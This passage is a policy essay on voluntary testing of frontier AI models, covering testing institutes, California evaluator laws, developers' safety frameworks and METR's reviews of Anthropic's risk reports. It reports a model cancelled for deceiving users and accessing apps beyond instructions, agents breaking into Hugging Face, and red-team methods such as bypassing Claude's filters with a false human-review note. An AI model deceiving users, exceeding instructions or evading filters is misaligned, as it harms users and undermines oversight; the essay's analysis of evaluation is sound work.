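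American nuclear power shows how a private evaluator can benefit from a regulator. Drawing on other people's research on the industry, King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the companies that run nuclear plants assess one another's safety. The institute twice disclosed its own assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The institute rarely had to turn to the commission, which one scholar called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". UK AISI has no British regulator it could turn to in the same way.

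Nuclear companies also risked less by being honest, because there were few of them and government regulation limited competition between them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on a whole industry. Companies in a small industry have a stronger reason to discipline the worst among them, because each bears a larger share of the damage to the industry's reputation. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely.

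### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Los Angeles is the best case for publicity, so it is a useful standard for comparison.

| | Los Angeles restaurants | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | County inspectors, at random times | Developers, and outsiders whom they mostly have to admit |
| What buyers see | One letter in the window | Technical reports on different tests, if anyone publishes them |
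| Who suffers from a bad product | Mostly the customer | Often somebody who never bought it |
| What else a bad score suggests | Nothing that a customer would want | Sometimes a more capable product |
| Alternatives for the buyer | About 20,000 other restaurants | A handful of companies |
| Whether the seller knows how to improve | Yes; for example, keep food at the right temperature | Not always |
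| What the law adds | Compulsory display, and closure after two scores below 60 | In the EU, powers to demand changes or a recall; in Britain, nothing comparable |

Some of these differences are easy to fix. Evaluators could agree on a common scale, and a government could require companies to print the result where customers will see it. That requirement would be a law, though a lighter one than a rule on releases. The studies of restaurants and schools are mostly evidence about laws of this type, so they give less support to the case for having no statute at all.

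Having only a few sellers is partly an advantage. People can remember a ranking of seven companies and a journalist can check it, unlike a ranking of every restaurant in Los Angeles. Large customers such as banks and governments may also have enough bargaining power to demand a fix. But a diner who sees a C can go to a nearby restaurant with an A, whereas buyers who want a frontier model cannot punish a developer by switching if every leading developer's models have the same weakness.

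The mismatch between customers and victims is harder to fix, because better labels would not make buyers care more about strangers. Liability would help more, since a company that expects victims to sue has a reason to worry about them whether or not its customers do.

### Grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives the leading developers letter grades. No company scored above a C+ in the 2025 editions. The grades are easy to read, but they cover a company's general conduct, so they don't tell a buyer whether a particular model passed a particular test. Developers also don't have to display their grades.

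Measuring whether such grades change anything is difficult. In Los Angeles, cities adopted the rule at different times, so economists could compare graded restaurants with thousands that had not yet received a card. The index grades the leading developers all at once, which leaves no similar comparison group. Demand for AI has also been growing for reasons unrelated to safety, so a company's sales may rise after a D even if they would have risen more with an A.

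Several events of the past two years bear on the question, but none settles it. Anthropic has tried harder than most to be known for caution, yet it replaced its hard safety commitments, presumably because it judged that the damage to its reputation would hurt it less than falling behind its competitors. Going by the example, we should expect this when a rival is ready to take the customers.

The strongest case for publicity is probably OpenAI's decision to let four evaluators work inside the company, which it announced within three months of METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. Public embarrassment may well have helped. But the break-in had embarrassed OpenAI before METR published anything, and the company changed evaluators' access on terms it largely controlled.

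OpenAI's reported fixes to GPT-5 are weaker evidence for this view, because OpenAI made them before releasing the model. Private reporting led to the fixes, unless OpenAI acted because it expected UK AISI to publish.

A version of the Yelp experiment would give better evidence than any of these cases. A cloud company that sells several developers' models could show safety grades to a random half of its business customers and see whether they chose different models from the other half.

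## The view that capacity built now makes later law possible

Los Angeles County was able to vote for restaurant grades just a month after the television film because its inspectors were already scoring kitchens. Officials only had to decide that customers should see the scores. Without inspectors, the county would first have had to hire and train them and agree on a scoring system, and by then the public might have lost interest.

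Some defenders of voluntary AI testing expect it to help make later laws possible. A law that forbids the sale of models with a dangerous capability cannot be enforced until someone can tell which models have it. These defenders think testers who cannot stop a release today are still worth paying, because enforcing a later law will require them and legislators may be more willing to pass a law that someone is ready to enforce.

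### Why legislators might wait for testers

Several people made this argument in reply to the ControlAI adviser's post on LessWrong. One wrote that any rule that really constrains AI companies needs a means of enforcement, and that lawmakers find it convenient if one already exists. With testing organisations in place, a statute would only have to make developers' voluntary cooperation mandatory. Another called it a chicken-and-egg problem, since it is hard to pass a regulation before anyone has worked out the technical details. Legislators could instead create a powerful agency and let it settle the details later, but the commenter thought this would take more political will and might produce a slow, ineffective bureaucracy.

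A related argument is that legislators who doubt AI will become very dangerous might vote now for a strict rule that applies only if a test finds a stated capability. Many of them would support strict rules if they expected the danger, and if they are right about AI, the rule will restrict no one. This requires a test that both sides accept in advance and testers whose past warnings the sceptics can check. Legislators must also know what result would change their minds, which few people can predict.

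The commenter who compared AI with medicines conflated two dates. Congress required proof of safety in 1938 and added proof of efficacy in 1962.

The 1938 law fits the argument well. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had inspectors and chemists, who tracked down most of the supply, and it could start reviewing new drugs soon after Congress gave it the job. The 1962 law fits less well. It also covered drugs the FDA had let onto the market since 1938, and the agency could not review them all itself, so in 1966 it turned to the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy organised panels of outside experts to assess thousands of products, and the work went on for many years. Congress had passed the law without this capacity in place, though the lack of it delayed part of the law's effect.

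Evaluation capacity may make a law work sooner once it passes, and it may also make the law more likely to pass. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

### What readiness is worth

The first claim can be illustrated with numbers, though again they are invented. Suppose a testing body costs 1 unit a year. If a law arrives and the government has no such body, the law goes unused for two years while the government builds one, and the public loses 10 units in each of those years. Having the body ready therefore saves 20 units. If the law has the same 5% chance of arriving every year, a year of readiness is worth 0.05 × 20, or 1 unit, which equals its cost. Building now is worthwhile if the chance is higher than 5%. A new body needs two years to become fully ready, but allowing for that raises the break-even chance only to about 5.1%.

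Capacity also becomes outdated. If half of it is out of date when the law arrives, the law still lies idle for one year, readiness saves only 10, and the break-even chance doubles to 10%. This is a serious worry for AI tests, since models went from solving none of UK AISI's expert hacking puzzles to solving most of them in only about a year. Skilled staff and testing software last longer than the tests, so a body stays ready only if someone keeps paying it to write new tests.

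California's experience suggests that two years is a plausible estimate. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, a law that sets standards for organisations that test AI. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first of them, nearly 16 months after the signing, even though METR, Apollo and other evaluators already exist. But if developers need a year or two to prepare for a law anyway, the government can build its testing body in the meantime, so having one ready in advance is worth less.

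The discussion so far has assumed that testing does not affect the chance of a law. Supporters of testing think it raises the chance, because alarming results persuade legislators and working tests make a bill look practical. The ControlAI adviser's complaint about diverted effort implies that testing lowers it.

Suppose that if a government does no testing, a law has a 10% chance of passing each year, and that a working law is worth 10 a year. Such a government then waits ten years on average for the law and another two to get testers in place. The table compares this 12-year wait with what happens if the government starts testing now.

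| Yearly chance of a law once testing exists | Average wait for a working law | Gain from a shorter wait | Cost of testing until the law arrives | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 12.5% | 8 years | 40 | 8 | +32 |
| Stays at 10% | 10 years | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| Falls to 8% | 12.5 years | −5 | 12.5 | −17.5 |

Testing's effect on politics outweighs all its other effects. Testing does more harm than good if it cuts the yearly chance of a law from 10% to anything below about 9.2%, and a rise of similar size would nearly double the benefit. Critics and supporters therefore each have to prove only a small effect, but nobody can measure the yearly chance of a law to within a percentage point. Researchers can instead check how testing bodies fared when policy changed, and whether evaluators contributed to the laws that did pass.

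### The American institute and the turn of May 2026

Axios traces the US government's AI testing body, then called the AI Safety Institute, to President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The institute survived the revocation and now has a different name.

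It lost standing, though. The new administration renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety", and Axios reported that it was expected to shift from making AI safe to speeding it up. Its staff still kept testing. They published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became CAISI's director in the spring of 2026 but was reportedly out after four days, and Chris Fall took over.

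In early May 2026 the administration changed course. A day after reports that the White House was considering clearing new models before release, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two agreements from 2024. According to NIST, the agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and CAISI by then ran a taskforce of experts from across government who took part in evaluations or commented on them. Had Trump closed the institute when he revoked Biden's order, officials would have had to start from nothing a month after Anthropic announced Mythos.

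This is the best real example of readiness value, and it was cheap. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But CAISI probably did not cause the change of policy. Its staff had been testing models for about two years without a policy change, and the immediate worry in spring 2026 was what the newest models could do to computer networks.

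The institute did not get the main role afterwards either. Trump's June 2026 order asks developers to give the government early access voluntarily, and it left the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, to define which models count, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted CAISI's considerable technical expertise and thought the new arrangements might build on its evaluations. But *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by August the NSA had taken a key role in the testing programme. Readiness is worth less when another body can do much of the same job, and the NSA had skilled hackers and classified computers long before anyone founded an AI institute.

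CAISI had also begun to lose capacity. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after three months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. If so, the government valued their expertise but wanted the people more than the institution. An outsider who had hoped for an independent testing body, ready to serve a future regulator, would count that as a loss, even though the expertise stayed in government.

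### Who helped to write the laws

The commenter who listed existing AI laws under the LessWrong post also said that evaluators had often been "quite instrumental" in getting them passed, but added "as far as I'm aware" and gave no details. Records of who drafted and supported these laws somewhat support the claim, but mostly for the later laws.

The EU's AI Act can owe little to government testers, because its negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, about a month after Britain and the United States announced their institutes. Testers have a closer connection to the Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, which explains how providers of general-purpose models can comply. The 13 independent experts whom the European Commission appointed to lead the drafting included Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped to found UK AISI, and Alexander Zacherl, who had worked there. A testing body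 funded by Britain had thus trained people who went on to write rules for the EU. The calculation leaves out this benefit because it counts only the law of the country that does the testing.

California took a longer route. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, and asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended greater transparency, whistleblower protection and legal protection for third-party evaluators, without backing any particular bill. The 24 people they thanked for reviewing a draft included computer scientists, law professors and policy researchers, but none was listed as coming from METR, Apollo or a government testing institute. Two of the writers, Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel, and two of the reviewers, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, were also among the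 13 who led the EU drafting. Judging by these names, university and policy researchers did more than professional testers to connect the two efforts, although the testers' published results may have influenced both efforts.

The California report also bears on whether legislators hold back when tests are weak. Bommasani and colleagues cited the "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" as one reason to draw on other kinds of evidence, such as history and simulations. Because the evidence was limited, they recommended policies that would generate more of it. This roughly fits the readiness argument, since immature tests led careful advisers to favour disclosure over rules triggered by test results.

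No testing body stands out among the public supporters of SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk that California passed later in 2025. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists a technology watchdog, a state oversight commission, a large trade union, several groups worried about AI going rogue, and Anthropic. The campaign group Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said that the governor's office had helped to shape the final amendments. Evaluators may still have given advice in private.

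By 2026 evaluators had become much more prominent. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators. That month Newsom signed SB 813 and a second law, AB 1405, which creates a public registry of evaluators. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, gave the closing remarks when a new association of evaluators launched in New York with United Nations officials. Newsom also asked experts to advise him by November on whether developers should have to let evaluators work inside their companies.

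California complicates the readiness argument because it has begun to license testers before obliging frontier developers in general to hire them. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework under which the state will check that testing organisations have suitable expertise and are independent of the companies they assess. AB 1405, in the 2025 version analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, requires auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out any audit that state law mandates. Legislators used a statute to help build testing capacity, and a government could do this without years of voluntary testing first.

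When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University, argued in remarks published by McNerney's office that current institutions could not design a regime for advanced AI. He compared asking them to do so with asking the ancient Greeks to write a Beethoven piano sonata before the technology existed to make such sounds. He concluded that people would have to invent new institutions. Private evaluators are one such invention, and writing SB 813 would have made little sense if none had existed.

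It is hard to say how much credit evaluators deserve, because AI agents attacked real organisations during tests in the summer of 2026, which would have put pressure on politicians anyway. But support for testing was already strong before the attacks. In a Carnegie Endowment survey that spring, about three in four Californians said the government should require tests of advanced AI. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said lawmakers had been moving towards testing before release for several years. The incidents probably explain why legislators acted in 2026, and the existence of evaluators helps to explain why they turned to independent testing.

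Bauer-Kahan also gave critics some support, saying evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. Evaluators with that worry may be timid witnesses when a legislature considers a strict bill.

Britain and the US federal government built two of the first testing institutes, and neither has a law that makes developers act on results. The EU and California legislated without a comparable institute of their own. This pattern may not mean that testing slowed legislation, because a government that dislikes regulation has an obvious reason to choose a voluntary institute, and its politics could explain both the testing and the missing law. Britain ruled out a regulatory role for UK AISI in the institute's founding paper, before it had tested much. South Korea did both, opening a testing institute and passing an AI law within about a month of each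 other in late 2024.

Advocates of a law have also based some of their arguments on the British institute. When the Commons committee listed the gaps in Britain's framework, it could point to a competent testing body that had no right to see new models. It is easier to argue for a legal power when someone is already able to use it. No published record shows that a bill failed because an institute existed, but a minister who used the institute as an excuse for delay would be unlikely to say so.

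### How many testers a law would need

How ready existing bodies are depends on how many people a law would need. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed estimate. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, most of them American, in fields such as aviation, medical devices and accounting. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves, and employed more people to do it, where mistakes could be catastrophic and a few companies dominated the industry. The researchers then scaled the staff numbers to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion a year.

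| Field | Staff who audit it | Equivalent for an AI industry of $25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Aviation safety | About 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | About 40 | 1,250–2,000 |

They concluded that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of auditors, and described their figures as rough first approximations. The largest estimate in the table is up to 20 times the smallest. Much of the gap comes from scaling by revenue, which turns forty people who audit a small industry into a huge workforce for a large one. AI revenue has grown since 2024, so the same method would now give higher figures, even though a company can double its sales of one model without creating more models to test.

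Counting the work directly gives a lower number. Stein and colleagues assume that a demanding test for a single threat could occupy up to a dozen people. If seven developers each release four models a year, and each model needs a month-long test for each of four threats, then at a dozen people per test the work comes to 1,344 person-months, or about 112 people employed all year. UK AISI already has more than 100 technical staff, so it may be close to the size needed for this basic testing. It would also need people to check companies' security and paperwork, and lawyers to defend its findings.

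CAISI is much further away. If an employee costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, its whole budget would pay for 40 people and no computing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to an AI model, which is 4% of CAISI's annual budget. OpenAI supplied that access free, and the model METR used was from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

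Private evaluators could fill part of the gap. Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies run the most sensitive tests, such as those that examine a model's inner workings or bear on national security. Private auditors, under public supervision, would handle most checks of how a company manages risk, along with standardised tests that need no special access.

Governments may not be able to build all the necessary skill in advance. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity learned through continued access to companies' information and used what they learned to write clearer standards. Over time, private auditors could take over some of the work. A tester that developers can shut out, as they shut out UK AISI for 17 days in September 2026, learns more slowly. Voluntary testing can prepare a government to run the first tests under a new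 law, but the regulator would still have to learn part of the job after the law gave it access.

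## Whether developers act on results they are free to ignore

Until a law requires a response, a bad result changes a model only if the developer chooses to act on it. People who want binding rules expect developers to ignore such results, while defenders of voluntary testing expect them to respond often enough to make the tests worth running. Both sides can now cite real cases. Differences in how much developers had to give up to act on the results explain the apparent contradiction.

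The example of the thousand models suggests that a self-interested developer will repair a flagged model only if the repair is cheap enough. A flagged model has a 25% chance of being dangerous, and the developer gains 2.5 on average by releasing it unrepaired. If engineers can make the model safe first, the developer gains 10 minus the cost of the repair, so it will pay for any repair that costs less than 7.5. If the repair costs more, the developer releases the model unrepaired, and the public loses an average of 42.5 per model.

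### Repairs that cost little

In September 2025 OpenAI and NIST each described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and files on a customer's behalf. Under certain conditions, the flaws would have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. CAISI's testers got past the product's other protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks AI agents, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

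Anthropic published a similar account that month. It had given CAISI and UK AISI access to the filters that stop its Claude models from giving dangerous advice. The testers found that they could get an exchange past a filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. They also found a way to disguise harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them. Anthropic patched the first weakness and redesigned the filters in response to the second.

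These accounts come from companies and an agency that all wanted voluntary testing to look worthwhile, but they are specific, and there is little reason to doubt that the repairs happened. The flaws would have stayed in place longer if nobody had looked for them, so external testing can lead to repairs even when the law attaches no consequence to the results.

But the developers gave up very little. A flaw that lets a stranger impersonate a customer is bad for business, and software companies routinely fix such flaws when outside researchers report them. OpenAI reportedly repaired GPT-5 after UK AISI found ways to extract biological weapons advice from it. That is somewhat better evidence that developers act on results they are free to ignore, since the likely victims were not customers, but OpenAI could still release the model after fixing the problem.

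Safeguards against biological misuse can become expensive, however, when they also block legitimate work. In October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply, which lists strong biological safeguards among the company's commercially costly decisions. Amodei said Anthropic adopted them because trials of how much its models help people with biology had produced worrying results, and because it had blocked possible attempts to misuse the models for weapons. Anthropic had earlier judged the cost of such safeguards reasonable, so they probably cost more than a quick repair but less than cancelling a product.

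### Two models that their developers held back

Amodei's list also includes the delay of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to about 50 companies in April 2026. Anthropic did this before UK AISI published its assessment, so it based the decision mainly on its own testing.

Anthropic may have had other motives. Critics had already suggested that it was short of computing power or wanted publicity. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, saw an obvious commercial incentive for a company to exaggerate how capable its models are and how far ahead it is. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each item on the list. Mowshowitz does not think any of the decisions were "nefarious schemes", but suspects that other legitimate considerations forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see. The company may also have feared lawsuits if criminals used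 its model to attack hospitals or banks.

These motives can coexist with a sincere concern about safety. If Anthropic was short of computing power, for instance, restricting the model would have been cheaper, but the test results would still have given it a reason to restrict the model rather than charge more for it. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

Anthropic also probably had few sales to lose to a rival when it held Mythos back. The next best model in UK AISI's network simulation was Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, so customers who could not get Mythos had no better hacking model to switch to, at least until UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a few weeks later.

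On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the same day that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also been willing to go beyond what a user asked for without asking for further directions.

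OpenAI's own tests produced these results. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly on tasks done without human help. Giving that up was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI had other new models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only a week before the cancellation, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

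The model's faults also made it a worse product. A company that gives an AI agent access to its files does not want the agent to open other applications without permission and then lie about what it did. OpenAI had particular reason to worry about this in September, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been hard to defend to customers, or in court after another incident. Responsible Care members cut accidents at their own plants but not pollution. OpenAI's decision fits this pattern because a disobedient agent would hurt paying customers first.

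Mythos is the more interesting of the two cases because Anthropic limited its sale partly to protect people from hackers, and most of those people would never have bought the model.

| Case | What the developer did | Whose results prompted it | What the developer gave up | Other reasons to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Fixed two flaws within a business day | CAISI's | Almost nothing | Customers were the likely victims |
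| Claude's filters, 2025 | Patched and redesigned them | CAISI's and UK AISI's | Engineers' time | Avoiding a scandal over misuse |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Restricted it to about 50 companies | Its own | Wider sales | Publicity; possibly scarce computing power; fear of lawsuits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Cancelled the release | Its own | An October launch | The faults made it a poor product; the recent Hugging Face break-in |

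OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 in 2026, but under pressure from the US government, so the delay is weak evidence of what developers do without such pressure.

In these cases, outsiders prompted the cheap repairs and the developers' own staff prompted the expensive decisions, partly because developers have far more access to their models and test them earlier. This pattern supports the ControlAI adviser's claim that no external evaluator has forced a company to hold a model back. It doesn't support the broader claim that evaluation is useless without law, since both companies needed capable testers of their own to find out what they had built.

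Holding a model back from sale may also improve safety less than it appears to. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thought it risky to keep powerful models for internal use only and urged Anthropic to release Mythos. A company's own staff can give a model access to its code and research systems, and few outsiders can see what happens there. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misaligned behaviour is less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from use inside the company. If the same is true at OpenAI, cancelling a release reduces this risk only if the company also restricts its own use of the model.

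Barak's argument is weaker for a model whose main danger is that criminals could use it. Keeping Mythos away from the public gave network defenders time to prepare, regardless of how Anthropic's staff used the model.

### Promises made in Washington and Seoul

Individual cases show that developers sometimes act on evaluation results, but not how reliably they do so. Since 2023, governments have collected promises from the leading companies, and researchers have scored how well the companies kept them.

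In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect their weights from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. Nine more companies signed later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

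A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, since companies have sensible reasons not to describe their security in detail. The scores measure how much an outsider could check, which is useful because a company is under little pressure to keep a promise that nobody can check.

The White House commitments mostly concerned testing, security and disclosure rather than what a company should do about a bad result. The most important promise to act on results came in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, later joined by others, agreed to define thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

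In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in dangerous industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and organises responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve would have scored only 52%.

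A low score on that scale does not mean a company broke its promise, because Seoul's signatories never agreed to meet the standards of the nuclear or aviation industries. The most damaging gap is that almost none of the companies had specified a level of capability at which they would pause development. Without such a threshold, no test result can put a company in breach of its promise to stop.

Developers have lapsed more clearly on disclosure. In March 2025 Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, calling it experimental, and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of violating the commitments it had made in Seoul. The complaint appears to have had few consequences for Google, as critics of voluntary commitments would predict.

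### Rewriting the promise

A company can also change a specific promise before it becomes hard to keep. The three leading American developers all revised their frameworks in 2025, and each revision gave the developer more room to proceed, though some also added protections.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before making any adjustment, it would confirm that the risks in the world had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

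Google DeepMind had added a similar qualification two months earlier. Its Frontier Safety Framework said that some protections do society little good unless every relevant company adopts them, and that DeepMind's own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others did the same. In September 2025, DeepMind tightened another part of the framework by extending its pre-launch safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

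Anthropic's changes were smaller at first. On 14 May 2025 it amended its Responsible Scaling Policy so that the security standard it was about to apply no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with unusual access or skill who try to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. A requirement that a company can relax a week before it applies is a weak constraint, though one could reasonably think that no company yet knows how to stop such insiders.

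In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause. Calvin criticized the company for this in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. He also objected to a second document, a "frontier compliance framework", which he called weaker than the scaling policy because it contains no binding commitments on how the company uses models internally. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed both changes for flexibility.

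Anthropic has also since updated its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons, according to its August Risk Report. An updated threshold can be better than the old one, particularly when the old one proved impossible to measure, but Anthropic still sets the thresholds for its own models.

The companies' main reason for these changes is competition. They argue that holding a model back does little for safety if a rival sells the same dangerous ability without safeguards. Amodei adds that a long pause would reduce Anthropic's ability to improve how others behave. He calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which a company raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly, and he believes this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

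But the argument from competition applies to almost any costly safety measure. Amodei's argument also depends on the rest of the industry copying good practices as well as models. The companies do seem to have copied each other in one respect, since Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks all now allow them to do less if their rivals do less.

A conditional promise can still restrain a company that is comfortably ahead, as Anthropic probably was when it restricted Mythos. A company that makes a modest promise and means to keep it may also be more trustworthy than one that makes an ambitious promise and later withdraws it. But under the current frameworks, companies promise least when two or three of them have similar models and each fears losing ground, which is when a law would matter most.

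### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's new policy replaces the old promises to stop with published risk reports that outsiders check. METR has reviewed several of these reports in 2026, and its reviews show in unusual detail what happens when an evaluator finds fault but cannot compel changes.

The first reviews covered Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in the year. In March METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether the model might sabotage the company's work, and criticised the strength of its reasoning and the sensitivity of the tests for misalignment. By then Anthropic had sent METR a revised report, which METR expected to be similar to the updated public version.

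In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had based part of its case on a survey of people who used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a negative one. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

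METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic was expected to revise the public text, so the review probably improved the company's reasoning. But the review arrived about three months after the release, too late for any criticism to delay it.

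The most important review came on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the part of the August report that deals with models pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low. It argued that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting in secret, that the misalignment it already knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely. It also argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some of this turned out to be wrong.

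METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but it based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities and much less on the alignment training and safeguards. That makes the conclusion temporary, since each new model is more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

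METR worked from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer or legislator who read only the published report would therefore have got too favourable an impression of the monitoring, and could not have corrected it without METR.

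Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight, and they saw no internal data beyond the report itself. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped METR from publishing it, but it did neither, even though the judgement was damaging. METR changed some wording and details but none of its conclusions. However, nothing obliged Anthropic to answer the criticism, strengthen its monitoring or hold back its next model, and evaluators that need permission to publish may not always get it.

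Anthropic had by then promised better access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over METR's risk analyses (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November under a high-access arrangement, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research, which Anthropic had set so that it would know when to take more care. No independent body or statute determines how such a disagreement is settled or what should follow from it.

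METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) alarmed people in the field that month. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster, which may well be true, so readers had to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

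In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR has too few staff and is too close socially to the companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. An accountant with such close ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

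The October and November reviews partly answer the criticism that evaluators lack independence, because a captured evaluator would be unlikely to say publicly that its host's evidence was far from adequate. They don't answer the criticism that evaluators lack authority. A bank that ignores its supervisor can lose its licence, whereas Anthropic can ignore METR and continue as before. The comparison with bank supervisors would be accurate only if a regulator backed the evaluators.

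### Results that never become public

All of these cases are public, which limits what anyone can learn from them. A company gets some credit for cancelling a model for safety reasons, but it has good reason to keep quiet if it releases a model despite a bad result.

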